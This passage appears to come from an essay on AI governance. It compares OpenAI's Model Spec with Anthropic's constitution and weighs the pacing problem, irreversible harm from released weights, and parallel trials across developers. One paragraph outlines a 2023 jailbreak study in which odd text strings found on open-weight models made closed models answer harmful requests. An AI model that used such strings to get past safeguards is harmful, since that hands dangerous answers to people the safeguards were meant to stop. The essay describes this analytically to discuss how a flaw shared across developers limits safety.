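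Anthropic has revised its constitution less often and more drastically. In 2024 it added the one principle from its public exercise, and in January 2026 it replaced the whole list of principles with a text in which it explains its reasons. In writing the new text, the company relied on expert advice and its own experience more than on any controlled comparison. Askell and colleagues write in the text that parts of it will probably look misguided in retrospect.

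thezvi contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A broad description of good character might need fewer revisions, because a model can apply it to a situation that nobody foresaw. On the other hand, it is harder to prove that a model has failed to show good judgement than that it has broken a specific rule. Anthropic's approach may therefore cope better with rapid change and still be harder for outsiders to enforce.

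### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is closely associated with the term "pacing problem", which describes how technology changes faster than the laws and ethical oversight meant to control it. For example, the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. ChatGPT appeared while politicians were negotiating the Act, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models before it entered into force in August 2024.

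This is at least as much an argument against slow central law-making as against self-governance. Marchant himself has recommended "soft law" for AI, such as codes of conduct and private standards, because people can revise these without waiting for a legislature. The Model Spec is an extreme case of a rule its author can revise quickly, because OpenAI doesn't need anyone else's consent to change it. If OpenAI had to agree each change with four competitors and a panel of users, it might well lose most of its speed advantage.

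Revising rules quickly also can't fix a mistake that nobody can undo. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, as OpenAI did with o4-mini, but it can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded. Suppose every new leading model carries a 1% chance of causing some irreversible harm. The chance of such harm within five years is about 5% with one new leading model a year, and about 30% with seven. Revising the rules after each release lowers that chance only if what rule-makers learn makes the next release safer, and they may learn very little from a year in which nothing goes wrong.

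The advice from the urchin fisheries is awkward, but it applies to harms of this kind. Developers need restraints before they know exactly what can go wrong, such as releasing a model to few people at first or keeping its parameters private until they have tested it. These restraints will sometimes delay a harmless model. That delay is reasonable when the feared harm is permanent, but not when the only change is in how formally a model addresses people.

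### When do many centres learn faster?

Defenders of polycentric governance reply that many decision-making centres at least adapt faster than a treaty. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years from adoption to entry into force, and a city could have tried several policies in that time. But a treaty can adapt more quickly if it includes a procedure for revision. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without every country having to ratify the change.

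The stronger argument for self-governance is that developers can run trials in parallel. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to reduce flattery and each takes six months to test. One developer testing them in sequence would need five years, while ten developers each testing a different one would need six months. If one method makes things worse, it affects only the users of that developer's model.

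A large company could do much of this alone, though. It could give ten versions of a model to ten random groups of its own users, which would allow a far better comparison than one between ten companies' models, which also differ in many other ways. The case for separate developers has to rest instead on the risk that one company may never consider an idea that another would try, or may find that a harmful version earns more money and keep quiet about it. With several independent developers, somebody is more likely to test the neglected idea or publish the embarrassing result.

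The difference between OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's emphasis on character could be a valuable trial of this kind. To learn from it, someone would have to test both companies' models on the same situations, including some that neither text covers. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the written rules or some other part of the training caused any differences in the models' behavior.

Copying rules can undermine a trial or put its results to use, depending on when it happens. Stockholm copied London's congestion charge after seeing it work. If an AI developer copies a rival's rules before anyone knows how well they work, only one set of rules gets tested instead of two. Such copying would be easy, since OpenAI put the February 2025 version of its Model Spec in the public domain so that others could use and adapt it. Copying early may still be an improvement for a small developer with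 no staff to write its own rules.

Developers can also share a flaw without copying each other's rules. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings also worked on closed models, whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see. At their most effective, the attacks succeeded more than half the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. Having several developers therefore limited the flaw, but someone who wanted a harmful answer could still use one of the more vulnerable models.

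Having several developers check for a fault gives much less protection when they can all miss it for the same reason. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of overlooking a certain fault, all five will overlook it about once in 100,000 cases. But if they all depend on the same test, and that test hides the fault in 5% of cases, all five will overlook it at least 5% of the time, which is at least 5,000 times as often. Adding five more developers who use the same test would hardly change that.

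Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured something close to this in more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen independently among three equally tempting wrong answers, they would have agreed about 33% of the time. These were errors of fact and reasoning, so errors about values might be less alike. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If that continues, parallel trials will protect people less as models improve, even if the number of developers stays the same.
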